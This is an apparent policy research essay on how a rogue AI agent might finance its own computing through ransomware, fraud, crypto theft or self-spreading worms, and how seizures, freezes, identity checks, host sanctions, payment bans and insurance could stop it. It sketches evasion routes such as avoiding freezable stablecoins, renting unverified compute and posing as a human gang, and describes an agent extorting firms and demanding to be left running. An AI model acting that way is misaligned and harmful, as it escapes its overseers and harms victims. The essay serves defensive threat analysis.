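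Colonial paid a ransom of $4.4 million in bitcoin, according to Security Intelligence. The FBI recovered 85 percent of the coins, but they were worth only $2.3 million, about half the ransom, because the price of bitcoin had fallen. Robinson, in *US Authorities Seize the Affiliate’s Share of the DarkSide Ransom*, identifies the recovered coins as most of the affiliate's share. An affiliate carries out attacks with a gang's ransomware and gives the gang a cut, which the FBI seems not to have recovered in this case.

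Tracing alone would not have recovered any of the money. Authorities can take bitcoin only by getting the private key or intercepting the coins at a business that handles them, as Chainalysis explains in Crowdfund Insider's *On-Chain Balances Linked to Illicit Activities Now Exceed $75B*.

An agent might find it harder than a person to protect its wallet key. It has to store the key on a computer, and if it rents that computer, the owner can search it. If several copies of the agent spend from one wallet, each needs the key, so investigators have to find only one copy. But police can't question an agent or search its home, and it would have only cryptocurrency to seize. In a case against an alleged user of the Zeppelin ransomware, American authorities seized $2.8 million in cryptocurrency, $70,000 in cash and a luxury car, according to the US Department of Justice.

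Investigators can start early in extortion cases because victims know when they are about to pay, and to which address. FATF found that when exchanges report a ransom, they usually suspect that a customer is buying coins to pay it. In the first half of 2021, the companies that help victims respond to attacks filed about 63 percent of all ransomware-related reports in the United States. Such reports would work just as well against an AI agent, but only if victims or their advisers come forward. Many don't, because they fear for their reputation, expect retaliation or worry that paying was illegal.

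### How much of the money authorities recover

The Colonial recovery was unusually successful. The BlackSuit gang (also called Royal) has collected more than $370 million in ransoms, according to a US Homeland Security estimate reported by the news site teiss. Authorities seized about $1.09 million of the gang's money after a cooperating exchange froze it (Toulas, 2025, *US govt seizes $1 million in crypto from BlackSuit ransomware gang*).

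For a broader comparison, Global Ledger's *The 2026 Laundering Race Report* (2026) covers 255 cryptocurrency thefts, and MEXC gives the shares that were frozen and returned.

| Money | Total | Frozen, seized or returned |
|---|---|---|
| Colonial's ransom | $4.4 million | $2.3 million (52%) |
| DarkSide's known ransoms from October 2020 to June 2021 | over $90 million | $2.3 million, from Colonial's ransom (under 3%) |
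| BlackSuit and Royal ransoms | over $370 million | $1.09 million (about 0.3%) |
| Cryptocurrency thefts in 2025 | $4.04 billion | 9.5% frozen, 6.5% returned |

The figures for the two gangs count only one seizure each, so the real shares may be higher. In July 2025 the FBI announced that it had seized bitcoin worth $2.4 million from an alleged member of Chaos, a gang that former BlackSuit members probably founded, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Including this seizure would bring BlackSuit's share to about 1 percent. But authorities publicise their successes, so the average across all gangs is probably lower than these cases suggest.

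Seizures would have to be far larger to make extortion unprofitable. In the crowding example from the previous section, the agents on the first server bring in about $1.6 million a year before losses and pay $275,000 in rent. Ignoring the cost of attacks, authorities would have to stop about 83 percent of the ransoms before that server lost money.

Investigators can identify much more criminal money than they can seize. Chainalysis found more than $75 billion in crime-linked cryptocurrency in wallets and on platforms (Nicolle, 2025, *Governments weighing crypto reserves target $75 billion pot*). *Crypto-Asset Recovery*, from the British security think tank RUSI, attributes this gap to uncertain laws, poor international coordination and a lack of training.

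Ransoms are also only a small part of the money that investigators have to trace. Criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026), about a hundred times what ransomware gangs collected. Governments would probably pursue a known rogue agent much harder than an ordinary gang of the same size, so the low recovery rates may understate what they could recover.

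### Freezing the money

An exchange swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money or other cryptocurrency. It usually holds its customers' coins, so it can block an account when police ask it to. Criminals have become more careful about sending money straight to exchanges. Direct transfers from illicit wallets to exchanges fell from about 40 percent of quarterly flows in 2021 and 2022 to about 15 percent in the second quarter of 2025, according to Chainalysis data reported by MEXC.

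Companies that issue stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar, can also freeze money. Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, can block an address from sending or receiving it, as DL News' *Tether helps US feds by freezing $344m in USDT tied to crime* explains. In 12 months Tether froze more than $2.24 billion at 4,858 addresses, according to EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, and it has unblocked only 3.6 percent of the addresses it has ever blocked. But these figures cover all kinds of crime. Ransomware gangs still mostly use bitcoin, according to Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), and bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it.

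*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2026) argues that cryptocurrency is dangerous for an AI agent to have because no bank can block its payments. The paper is right that nobody can freeze a bitcoin account, but it goes too far in claiming this of every account on a blockchain (the technology behind cryptocurrency), since Tether routinely freezes accounts.

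An agent therefore has to choose between bitcoin, which can lose value quickly, and a stablecoin, which avoids the price swings but which its issuer can freeze. Colonial's bitcoin lost almost 40 percent of its value in about a month, and a loss like that would cut the running time an agent could buy by the same proportion.

About half of the cryptocurrency stolen in 2025 was still unspent when Global Ledger analyzed the thefts, and some of the thieves were probably waiting for attention to fade. An agent that has to pay for rented machines can't wait as long.

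The US government could try to take a rogue agent's money even if no human owned it, because it can bring a civil forfeiture case against property itself, without convicting anyone. The US Department of Justice announced such a case against the proceeds of investment fraud in *United States Files Civil Forfeiture Complaint Against $225M in Funds*. A case against a rogue agent's money might even be easier to win than one against a person's, because the agent couldn't appear in court to claim it.

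### Identity checks and sanctions

FATF's standards require countries to make exchanges identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Of the 86 jurisdictions FATF had assessed by January 2023, one fully complied with these standards and 63 complied only partly or not at all. FATF was still calling for stronger action in June 2025 (FATF, 2025).

Where exchanges do check identity, an agent has a problem that a human criminal doesn't. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) points out that software has no passport or legal status, so it can't use ordinary financial services unless a person or company sponsors it. An agent could pay someone to act for it, but that person could keep the money, since the agent can't sue.

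But an agent may not need an exchange at all if it can find a seller of computing that accepts cryptocurrency.

Governments can also impose sanctions, which forbid people and companies under their jurisdiction to deal with anyone listed. According to RUSI's *UK Sanctions Implementation and Strategy Taskforce*, Britain hopes that sanctions on ransomware criminals will expose their identities, make it harder for them to profit, and weaken other criminals' trust in the services they depend on. An agent has no identity to expose and a travel ban wouldn't affect it, but sanctions could still deter victims from paying it and suppliers from serving it. If it changed its name to avoid the sanctions, it would lose any reputation it had built for keeping its promises.

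Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, in *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, looked at what happened to 17 gangs after arrests, sanctions, freezes, the release of free decryption tools or the seizure of their leak sites. Seven gangs stopped, two changed their names, and eight continued, typically with fewer victims than before.

Some of the seven might have stopped anyway, because the average ransomware strain lasted only 70 days in 2022. Gangs stopped most often after authorities took down their leak-site servers, although 9 of the 13 experts Meurs and colleagues interviewed had expected such takedowns to be symbolic. This is mildly encouraging for efforts to stop a rogue agent, because authorities can take down a server without finding a person.

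### The sellers of computing

Seizures take part of an agent's money, but if nobody will rent machines to the agent, it can't spend any of its money on computing. Qu and colleagues call this the choke point for an agent that has funds but depends on a single host or on an account that requires proof of identity.

Some sellers of computing leave a gap by accepting cryptocurrency without checking who the customer is. FATF's standards cover banks, exchanges and certain other businesses, but not companies that rent out processors. It is unclear how much suitable capacity these sellers have. A seller whose servers can run a strong model has equipment worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, which police could seize, and such a business is hard to hide.

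Governments already act against hosts that ignore complaints about criminal customers. The United States, Britain and Australia jointly sanctioned the Russian host Zservers for serving the LockBit gang, according to crypto.news. The Record reports that courts have sentenced several people to years in prison for running hosting or laundering services for ransomware gangs.

Prosecutors might find it harder to act when the customer is a rogue agent. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) explains that the main American hacking law requires proof that someone acted knowingly or intentionally, which is hard to get if nobody directed or expected what the agent did. But courts can treat people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as if they knew it. The law firm applies this principle to companies that deploy agents. The same principle might also cover a host that keeps serving a rogue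 agent after repeated warnings.

An agent's payments can also lead investigators to the agent itself. Tracing a human gang's money usually leads at best to an account in somebody's name, and that person may live where police can't reach them. An agent that rents its machines has to keep paying the seller, which gives investigators new transactions to follow. The seller knows which machines the agent is using, so authorities could have them switched off, though any copies elsewhere would keep running.

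Researchers and companies are making it more normal for software to make its own payments. Marino and Juels describe tools that let agents create wallets and send money. Xu proposes a market in which processor owners advertise capacity and agents bid for it from their own wallets. Agents' dependence on human sponsors is one of the better safeguards against rogue agents, but Xu regards it as a limitation to overcome.

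Marino and Juels would treat access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in itself. They want developers to test for it before releasing an agent, and they want fraud-detection systems to look for harmful behaviour by agents. As long as few agents pay for their own machines, sellers can treat any that do as suspicious. If millions do, sellers will need another way to recognise rogue agents, perhaps requiring a person or company to take responsibility for each agent's wallet.

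### Honest work, fraud and theft

The big advantage of honest work is that nobody tries to seize the proceeds. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which leading agents completed only about 2.5 percent of freelance projects, but agents have improved so much since then that the figure is probably out of date. If the blog-writing agent from the opening section kept up its weekly earnings, it would make about $10,000 a year. That is more than twice the cost of running a small model on a gaming card, but less than 4 percent of a year's rent for eight H100s.

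Some agents have done much better financially. Marino and Juels describe one called Terminal of Truths, which promoted a cryptocurrency token until its holding was worth more than $1 million. But somebody had given it the wallet and the tokens. Freelance websites also usually check the identity of the people they pay.

Fraud doesn't require breaking into anything, and a language model can hold many conversations at once. Victims of investment fraud think they are making money, so they may not go to the police until long after paying. The $225 million forfeiture case suggests that investigators can still trace the proceeds, at least when the sums are large.

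Cryptocurrency theft brings in the most money. Thieves took more than $3.4 billion in 2025, about 59 percent of it for North Korea, according to the Chainalysis figures in Fortune (2025). That is about four times what ransomware gangs collected. A thief also doesn't have to persuade a victim to pay or to trust a promise.

But a few enormous thefts make up much of the total. The theft from the exchange Bybit alone accounts for more than a third of the losses in Global Ledger's data. State hackers carried it out, and an ordinary agent should not expect to match them. Victims of theft also have good reason to report it, whereas a company that has paid a ransom may prefer to keep quiet. This may be why a larger share of stolen cryptocurrency gets frozen than the known seizures from ransomware gangs would suggest.

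With any of these sources of income, the agent still has to find someone who will rent it machines, unless it takes over machines directly.

### Machines that the agent doesn't pay for

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Older worms used a fixed set of attacks, so owners could stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks relied on. In 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built an experimental worm that uses a language model to work out a different attack for each machine (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). They tested it in 15 seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 machines. It copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run, or 61.8 percent of the network.

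The worm ran its model on processors it had taken over, so no AI company could cut it off and each new infection cost the attacker nothing. The researchers made the test easier for the worm by giving the machines common security flaws, but they also left out features that would have helped it hide.

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) study a more destructive kind of worm, which spreads widely and damages data. They argue that the main obstacle is finding "elite exploits", which take control of widely used software without its users doing anything. In their model, the expected damage from the first major worm attack rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year if AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such an exploit within three months.

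The estimate relies partly on a survey with only 17 to 21 respondents per round, and Halstead and Righetti advise treating the figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031. Halstead and Righetti now consider that forecast conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos is much better at developing exploits than the models available during the survey.

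Their model concerns people who use worms to do damage. A rogue agent seeking computing power would want the machines to keep working and their owners to notice nothing, so the damage estimates don't apply. It also might not need an elite exploit, since the worm that Guan and colleagues built used common flaws. The agent could spread slowly, as long as it gained machines faster than it lost them.

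Stolen machines are much less useful than rented ones, though. Most computers can't run a strong model. In the worm experiment, only machines with a graphics processor could run even the small model, and the other infected machines had to send their requests to those machines. Servers that can run a strong model are expensive, so their owners are likely to watch them. Losing the use of eight H100s costs an owner about $750 a day at market rents.

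Owners can also repair or unplug a machine at any time. If an agent needs ten suitable machines and owners reclaim each one after an average of ten days, it has to take over one replacement a day on average to keep ten.

Extortion may therefore still be the better option for an agent that can spend money. A ransom demand alerts the victim to the break-in, so an agent usually must choose between quietly using a company's processors and extorting it. Suppose a company in serious trouble has a 25 percent chance of paying $400,000 and the agent keeps 70 percent of any ransom. The expected gain is $70,000, enough to rent one H100 for about two years or eight for three months. Unless the company has many processors and is slow to notice the intruder, the agent gets more computing from extortion. But if nobody will rent machines to the agent, the ransom buys no computing, and even a few weeks on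 a stolen gaming card would give it more.

Stricter identity checks on rented machines would lead some rogue agents to steal computing power instead of extorting money. That would still be an improvement, because most of them would have to run weaker models and could lose their machines at any moment. To stop these agents altogether, the owners of processors would also have to notice when someone else is using their hardware.

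## Why each victim's interest works against the common defence

A ransom gives an extortionist money for new attacks and a reason to carry them out. Most of the harm from those attacks falls on others, so a victim that considers only its own losses will sometimes pay when refusing would be better for society as a whole.

### What a payment costs everyone else

The company in the earlier ransomware example would pay up to $640,000 to recover its files. If the attacker demands $400,000, the company gains $240,000 by paying. Suppose the payment also leads to attacks that do $600,000 of harm, spread evenly over 10,000 firms, including the one that paid (these figures are also invented). The company's share of that harm is only $60, so it is still far better off paying, but the 10,000 firms together suffer a net loss of $360,000.

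If extortionists attack 100 of these firms in a year and all 100 pay, the payments cause $60 million of harm, or $6,000 per firm when averaged over all the firms, attacked or not. The payers gain $24 million, or $2,400 per firm on the same basis. A firm that doesn't know whether it will be attacked could therefore expect to be $3,600 a year better off if nobody ever paid. But once a firm is attacked, it still does better by paying, whatever the other firms do.

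Economists call this kind of harm to others an externality. In the University of Kansas' *Corporate victims of ransomware may make matters worse by paying attackers* (2025), Debabrata Dey, a professor of artificial intelligence and information systems, compares it to a paper factory that pollutes a river and leaves the fishermen downstream to bear the cost. The harm from paying a ransom is harder to measure than pollution because it depends on what the attacker does next. A gang with millions in reserve would probably carry out its next attack with or without another $400,000, but a gang about to run out of money might not attack without it.

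Dey and Lahiri (2021), in *Should We Outlaw Ransomware Payments?*, work out when firms pay against their common interest. In their model, two firms each have a chance β of a breach in every period. Each ransom that either firm pays raises both firms' chance of a breach in the next period by αβ. A breached firm can pay the ransom r or refuse and lose a larger amount c. A dollar of next period's costs counts as δ dollars today. Both firms pay if

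c/r ≥ (1 − αβδ)/(1 − 2αβδ)

but they would be better off if neither paid as long as

c/r < 1/(1 − 2αβδ)

The table shows the results for a ransom of $400,000 when β is 0.1, δ is 0.9 and α is 2, so that each payment adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a breach.

| Cost of refusing | What the firms do | What is best for them together |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about $488,000 | Neither pays | Neither pays |
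| $488,000 to $512,500 | One pays and the other refuses | Neither pays |
| $512,500 to $625,000 | Both pay | Neither pays |
| Above $625,000 | Both pay | Both pay |

When refusing would cost each firm between $512,500 and $625,000, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does best by paying but all end up worse off than if they had all refused. Above $625,000, paying is the right choice even after counting the risk it adds for other firms.

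With only two firms, each payer bears half of the added risk. If the same total risk were spread across 10,000 firms, a payer would bear almost none of it, and firms would pay against their common interest whenever refusing would cost them between about $400,000 and $625,000.

People who face the same dilemma repeatedly can sometimes escape it by cooperating only with those who cooperated last time. Dey and Lahiri point out that this can't work here, because firms can often see that another firm has had a breach but not whether it paid.

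### Promising never to pay

A company could try to protect itself by announcing that it will never pay. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance of being attacked each year. An attack costs it $2 million if it refuses to pay, or an expected $1.76 million, including the $400,000 ransom, if it pays. If it plans to pay, its expected loss is $88,000 a year. If the announcement cuts the chance of an attack to 4 percent, the expected loss falls to $80,000 a year, even though refusing makes each attack more costly.

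The announcement is therefore worth making if attackers believe it. But the company faces what economists call a commitment problem, because keeping the promise after an attack costs it $240,000 and can't undo the attack. The announcement won't deter attackers who expect the company to give in.

Governments have the same problem with hostages. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used game theory to ask when a government should commit itself to never negotiating. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, describe the game:

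1. The government chooses how much to spend on deterrence, which makes an attempt to take hostages more likely to fail.
2. The terrorists estimate their chances of taking hostages and of winning concessions, and attack if they expect to gain.
3. If they take hostages, the government finds out how much refusing would cost and decides whether to concede.

A no-concession policy stops hostage-taking only under four assumptions:

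- The terrorists believe the government's pledge.
- The government knows beforehand what refusing will cost.
- The terrorists gain nothing unless the government concedes.
- The government spends enough on deterrence to make attempts fail.

Sandler and Arce consider all four doubtful in practice. Terrorists may value publicity or martyrdom, for example, and they may capture someone so important that the government would lose more by refusing than by conceding. The Reagan administration traded arms for three American hostages in 1985 and 1986 despite its policy against concessions, and Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren held at Maalot in 1974. To make its pledge believable, a government would need to limit its freedom to concede, perhaps through a constitutional amendment or a severe punishment for breaking the pledge.

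Concessions may still be harmful. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) studied kidnappings affecting three groups of countries and argued against making concessions.

The assumption about terrorists' gains fits ransomware better than terrorism, since a criminal who wants money gets little from a victim who refuses. The assumption about deterrence fits much worse. Cartwright and colleagues adapt Lapan and Sandler's game to ransomware and find that an attacker gives up only if the share of its attempts that fail is at least

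C/(F + C)

where C is the ransom and F is the cost of a failed attempt. If the ransom is $400,000 and a failed attempt costs $1,000, defences have to stop about 99.75 percent of attempts. If an AI agent cuts the cost to $100, they have to stop about 99.98 percent.

Cartwright and colleagues also point out that a government facing repeated hostage-takings bears the consequences of its own concessions, while most of the consequences of a company's ransom payment fall on other companies. A firm that expects many attacks might gain from a reputation for refusing to pay, but an attacker who uses agents to break into hundreds of systems at once may never learn of it.

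Governments face the same problem, since a town council pays for its own recovery but not for attacks on other towns. Sophos found that 72 percent of state and local governments paid, the highest share of any sector. Atlanta refused to pay a $51,000 ransom in 2018 and then spent $17 million rebuilding its systems, according to Dey and Lahiri. Paying would probably have saved Atlanta less than the difference, because it would have had to do some of that work anyway, but it's still easy to see why other cities paid.

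### Other conflicts of interest

A company that admits to a breach may face lawsuits, fines and lost customers, so it has a reason to pay quietly. Other companies then don't learn how the attacker got in, and police lose a chance to trace the money. Advisers can profit from secrecy too. According to Dey and Lahiri, Proven Data Recovery claimed to repair ransomware damage with its own technology while secretly paying the ransoms and charging its clients extra.

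The person who let an extortionist in may also help decide whether to pay. In October 2026 Coveware warned senior partners at law firms that extortionists were phoning and emailing them personally to trick them into causing a breach. Coveware expected the campaign to affect most of the 100 largest American firms. A partner who was tricked has a personal reason to favour paying for secrecy, even if that is bad for the firm.

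When a company invests in backups, it also helps other potential victims, because extortion becomes a little less profitable if the company can restore its files. Companies aren't rewarded for this benefit to others, so they will tend to spend too little on backups. Gregory's *Should there be a total ban on ransomware payments?* quotes the Ransomware Task Force, an expert group, as saying that limited data suggest most organisations worldwide are "still underprepared". This fits the theory but doesn't confirm it, since companies may also lack money or underestimate the danger.

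When an extortionist steals customers' data from a supplier, the supplier may decide whether to pay, while the customers bear much of the risk that the extortionist will break its promise to delete the data. In the Klue case, the customers were still exposed to extortion after somebody reportedly paid. A supplier may want to pay even if it doubts the data will be deleted, because it can then tell customers it did everything it could.

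Managers may also care too little about future attacks, especially if they expect to have left by then. In Dey and Lahiri's model, this means a lower δ. If managers value next period's costs at 50 percent of today's instead of 90 percent, both firms start paying when refusing costs $450,000, rather than $512,500. This is only the model's prediction, but Coveware reports similar behaviour in its cases, where executives facing their first attack are strongly averse to losses and tend to underestimate the chance that something will go wrong after they pay.

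Hospitals are the hardest case because patients bear much of the harm from delay, so a hospital's own finances may understate the case for paying. DCH Health System, which runs hospitals in Alabama, had to turn patients away after an attack in 2019 and paid an undisclosed ransom. If paying would prevent $2 million of harm to patients, it would be right even if it caused $600,000 of harm to other organisations. But extortionists also learn from each such payment that hospitals pay, which puts future patients at risk.

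### What companies say they would do

In June 2025 Censuswide surveyed 1,000 business leaders at British companies with revenue above £100 million. Commvault's *75% of UK Businesses Would Break a Ransomware Payment Ban* (2025) reports that 96 percent supported banning ransom payments in both the public and private sectors. But 75 percent said they would break a ban on private companies if paying were the only way to save their company, even if they faced criminal penalties. Only 10 percent said they would comply.

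The prisoner's dilemma predicts these answers, though they may sound hypocritical. A company can sincerely want a rule that stops everyone from paying and still expect to break it when its own survival is at stake.

Commvault, which commissioned the survey, sells data-recovery products and benefits when companies worry that they can't pay their way out of an attack. The question also described an extreme situation. Most victims can survive without paying, so the survey probably overstates how many would break a ban in an ordinary case. Only a third of the ban's supporters thought it would reduce attacks, so many must have supported it for other reasons.

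The UK government's *Ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) reports that 72 percent of respondents to its consultation supported banning ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Support was higher among respondents from those sectors (82 percent) than among the rest (69 percent), so the organisations the ban would bind were not simply trying to restrict others. Only 47 percent supported a separate system under which everyone else would have to report an intended payment and the government could block it. Respondents chose to take part, and only 233 answered the survey questions, so they may not represent British organisations in general.

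Sources conflict on whether British public bodies pay ransoms. *Ransomware payment ban* (Horton, 2025) reports a study by the security company Semperis in which 83 percent of British public-sector organisations had paid a ransom in the past year. The figure presumably covers only organisations that had been attacked, since it can't be true of all public bodies. But in ITPro's *Ransomware payments are banned in the public sector*, Stephen Boyer of the security company Bitsight says the British public sector "hasn't really been paying".

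### Why more victims refuse

Private interest probably does not always favour paying, since payment rates in Coveware's cases have fallen without a general ban on payment. Davison (2026), in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*, reports that several well-known organisations rejected large demands in the third quarter of 2026, even as the number of victims reached a record.

Coveware gives both private and public reasons for refusing to pay. Large companies increasingly understand that paying to suppress stolen data gets them almost nothing, and specialist privacy lawyers now usually start from the position that a client shouldn't pay. Coveware also argues that every refusal deprives attackers of money, and it criticises small "nuisance" payments made just to end a case.

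Private interest probably explains most of the decline in victims' willingness to pay for silence. If victims were refusing mainly to protect others, they should also have become less willing to pay for decryption keys. But about half of the victims with encrypted data in Sophos's surveys still pay, as they have for years, while Coveware's clients have become less willing to pay over stolen data alone. The comparison is rough because the two companies count different victims, but it suggests that victims refuse more because they distrust the extortionists than because they want to protect others.

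Public spirit can still tip a close decision. *Coping with Digital Extortion*, an experimental study of appeals to social norms, uses a model in which people may value not paying for its own sake. The same idea can be added to the formula for the highest ransom worth paying. If a victim values refusing at s dollars, the formula becomes

R = q(L − A) − s

The company facing a $400,000 demand for its encrypted files would refuse only if it valued refusing at more than the $240,000 it expects to gain by paying. Few managers would give up that much of their company's money to protect strangers. A company that expects to gain only $5,000 by paying needs much less concern for others to refuse.

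An extortionist that reliably kept its promises could reverse some of the recent progress. In the earlier data-theft example, payment could prevent $200,000 of losses, but the victim thought there was only a 20 percent chance that the attacker would keep its promise, so it would pay no more than $40,000. If the victim put the chance at 80 percent, it would pay up to $160,000. Victims who refuse because they distrust extortionists would start paying. Victims with good backups would still have little reason to buy a decryption key, and the most public-spirited would still refuse.

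### What a rogue agent changes

Paying a rogue agent could do much more harm to others than paying a gang. Criminals spend part of their income on cars and houses, but an agent could put nearly all of its income into computing power and further attacks.

Suppose the $600,000 of harm covers only the attacks that one ransom directly funds, and that those attacks lead to an average of m further payments, each with the same effect. If m is below 1, the total harm is $600,000/(1 − m), which is $1.2 million when m is 0.5 and $6 million when m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the harm keeps growing until the agent and its copies run short of victims or somebody stops them.

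Victims have no good way to estimate m, let alone the chance that the agent's copies will eventually cause a disaster. Nobody can tell whether a payment adds something closer to a one in 100,000 chance of $100 billion of damage or a one in a billion chance. The first would add $1 million to the expected harm, and the second would add $100.

Even a good estimate of the harm that paying causes would rarely change a victim's decision. If a payment adds $1 million of expected harm, spread evenly over 10,000 firms, the payer's own share is $100. A single payment would have to cause more than $2.4 billion of harm before the payer's share outweighed its $240,000 gain.

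The earliest payments probably matter most, because a new agent has no savings and one ransom could decide whether it survives. But the first victims are the least likely to know that they are dealing with a rogue agent. Some would refuse to pay if they knew, out of public spirit or fear of a scandal, so the agent has a reason to pose as an ordinary criminal gang. A norm against paying rogue agents would therefore have little effect unless investigators could identify the agents quickly.

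A company's own losses are just as poor a guide to the harm of giving in when an agent demands to be left running, because the agent can use the company's idle processors to attack others.

### Making it cheaper to refuse

Governments could give victims better reasons to refuse demands and report attacks, for example by stopping regulators and opposing lawyers from using a company's report against it. Companies would then have less reason to keep attacks secret, and investigators could more easily notice when several victims are dealing with the same agent. The law would still have to hold companies responsible for poor security, or they would have less reason to prevent breaches.

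In the UK government consultation, 63 percent of respondents supported mandatory reporting for all organisations and individuals, and 79 percent thought it would help the government understand the threat. Some worried that penalties would turn victims into criminals. A duty to report without legal protection could do that, and could also make frightened victims more secretive.

Shared negotiators could also help, because a negotiator who works for many victims knows which extortionists have broken promises and what others have paid. An agent would then find it harder to mislead each victim separately. But a negotiator who confirms that an agent keeps its promises makes the next victim more willing to pay. Negotiators also work for their current client, who wants a good deal rather than less extortion overall. To serve the common defence, they would need direction from someone who bears the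 cost of future ransoms, most obviously insurers.

Governments could also help pay for recovery. Dey and Lahiri suggest aid for companies that refuse to pay ransoms, possibly only once per company and on condition that it spends part of the money on better recovery systems and staff training. They would also tax ransoms, which could help fund the aid, but the tax would be easy to evade because payments are hard to track.

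In the example, the company would refuse a $400,000 demand if the government gave it just over $240,000 in aid, and this would prevent $600,000 of harm to others. But if only one victim in five would pay without aid, the government would also aid four that would have refused anyway, spending about $1.2 million for each payment it prevented.

Extortionists could also respond by demanding less. With $240,000 of aid available, the company would still pay $350,000. In Dey and Lahiri's *"Extortionality" in Ransomware Attacks* (2025), attackers who adapt to taxes and subsidies can even make victims more willing to pay, in which case a ban may be the only remedy.

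Low costs would let an AI agent demand less than a human gang could. If one victim in five pays and the extortionist loses 30 percent of each ransom, a gang that spends $24,000 per break-in needs ransoms of about $171,000 to break even. An agent that spends $3,000 needs only about $21,000. The government would have to offer the company about $469,000 in aid to make it refuse every demand that would cover the gang's costs, and about $619,000 to make it refuse every demand that would cover the agent's.

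Helping companies before an attack looks more promising. Cartwright and colleagues suggest that governments subsidise security or backups. These subsidies reduce what a victim could gain by paying, and they don't reward anyone for being attacked. If better backups meant that paying would prevent $200,000 of losses instead of $800,000, the company would pay at most $160,000, slightly too little for the gang to break even. The agent would still profit, but the largest ransom it could get would buy only 40 percent as much computing power as the original $400,000.

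## How kidnap insurers and cyber insurers affect what is paid

An insurer that covers many potential victims has one more reason than a single victim to resist large ransoms, because extortionists who profit from one customer may attack others. But insurance also makes ransoms affordable, and a victim who can claim the money back has less reason to haggle.

Kidnap-and-ransom insurance dates from 1932, after the kidnapping and killing of the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby son, according to RealClearBooks' *Kidnapping is a Very Efficient Business* (2019). Kidnap insurers have mostly succeeded in keeping ransoms down. In Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (2016), Anja Shortland, a political economist at King's College London, reports that most criminal kidnappings still settle for thousands or tens of thousands of dollars and that about 98 percent of insured hostages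 return safely. Cyber insurers have had much less success in keeping ransoms down.

### How the Lloyd's market keeps ransoms low

Nearly all kidnap insurance passes through Lloyd's of London, a marketplace made up of groups of insurers called syndicates. About 20 syndicates sell kidnap insurance or reinsure it, which means taking over part of another insurer's risk. They compete for customers but follow the same rules once somebody has been kidnapped.

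A typical case goes as follows:

1. The insurer immediately provides an experienced negotiator, known as a crisis response consultant, at no extra charge.
2. The consultant checks that the people demanding money really hold a living hostage.
3. Information from earlier cases tells the consultant what kidnappers in the area usually accept.
4. The family or employer makes a low first offer and raises it slowly, by less each time.
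5. The consultant arranges the delivery of the ransom and the release of the hostage.
6. The insurer shares the outcome confidentially with other insurers at Lloyd's.

Conversable Economist reproduces an example from Shortland's research. Kidnappers in Mexico seized the owner of a company, demanded $1 million and threatened to mutilate him. A consultant advised the family that earlier cases in the area had settled for around $100,000. The hostage's brother, the only person who spoke to the kidnappers, offered $40,000 and said the company was short of cash. He then raised the offer in smaller and smaller steps. After 16 days the hostage's wife pawned her rings, which brought the total to $99,814. The kidnappers accepted and released the hostage.

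Shrinking the increases probably matters as much as starting low. Suppose the brother had added $30,000 to his first offer, then $15,000, then $7,500, and kept halving the increase. His offers would never have passed $100,000. A kidnapper who noticed the pattern would expect to gain little by holding out another week, however rich the family was.

Holding settlements down so that extortion doesn't become more attractive is called ransom discipline. It is slow, and in the meantime the consultant charges by the day, the family suffers, and the employer's business is disrupted. Each syndicate is therefore tempted to settle quickly for too much, even though this raises later ransoms for all of them. If an overpayment adds a total of $1 million to later ransoms and 20 syndicates share the market equally, the one that overpaid bears only $50,000 of the increase.

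The syndicates can't solve this with an ordinary contract, because ransoms vary so much that nobody could prove in court that one was too high. But Lloyd's can exclude a syndicate that breaks the rules. Exclusion is a serious threat because victims rarely talk about their cases, so an insurer outside the market lacks the information to price the risk. The Economist's *How kidnapping insurance keeps a lid on ransom inflation* adds that syndicates also risk exclusion for hiring a negotiating firm that behaves irresponsibly.

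In *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (2017), Shortland explains this arrangement with an idea from the economist Ronald Coase. When firms' decisions harm one another and contracts can't prevent it, one would expect either a single firm to take over the market or a government to regulate it. Lloyd's does a little of both, since its members compete but must obey a common authority. The arrangement isn't perfectly stable, and *Ronald Coase and Hijack for Ransom* (Shortland 2015) reports price wars when new insurers cut corners on negotiations. The insurers also advise some uninsured victims for free, since one overpayment can raise ransoms for everyone.

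Kidnappers, like ransomware gangs, have to keep their promises if they want victims to go on paying, as Shortland told Marketplace (2019). Negotiators remember which groups kept their word.

Kidnap insurance therefore makes kidnappers more likely to release the hostage once paid. This raises the highest ransom worth paying, and on its own it would help kidnappers by letting them charge more. But insurers also bargain patiently, which keeps the settlement far below the most the family would pay.

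Most of this evidence comes from one researcher's work with people in a secretive trade, who have an interest in looking effective. The 98 percent figure is also not compared with the outcomes of similar hostages who had no insurance. Still, insurers have sold this cover profitably for decades, which they could hardly have done if ransoms had risen out of control.

### Somali pirates and government ransoms

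Ransom discipline broke down off Somalia. Piracy there was rare as long as the owners of hijacked ships were poor or patient, according to an account by Shortland published by King's College London. Then a few impatient owners and inexperienced governments paid large sums for quick releases, and the number of attacks rose sharply. The average ransom rose from $150,000 in 2005 to $5.4 million in 2010, according to Insurance Journal (2011). Pirates captured more than 300 merchant ships and about 3,000 seafarers between 2007 and 2012, according to Dua's *Hijacked* (2019). Stopping the boom required expensive naval and private protection.

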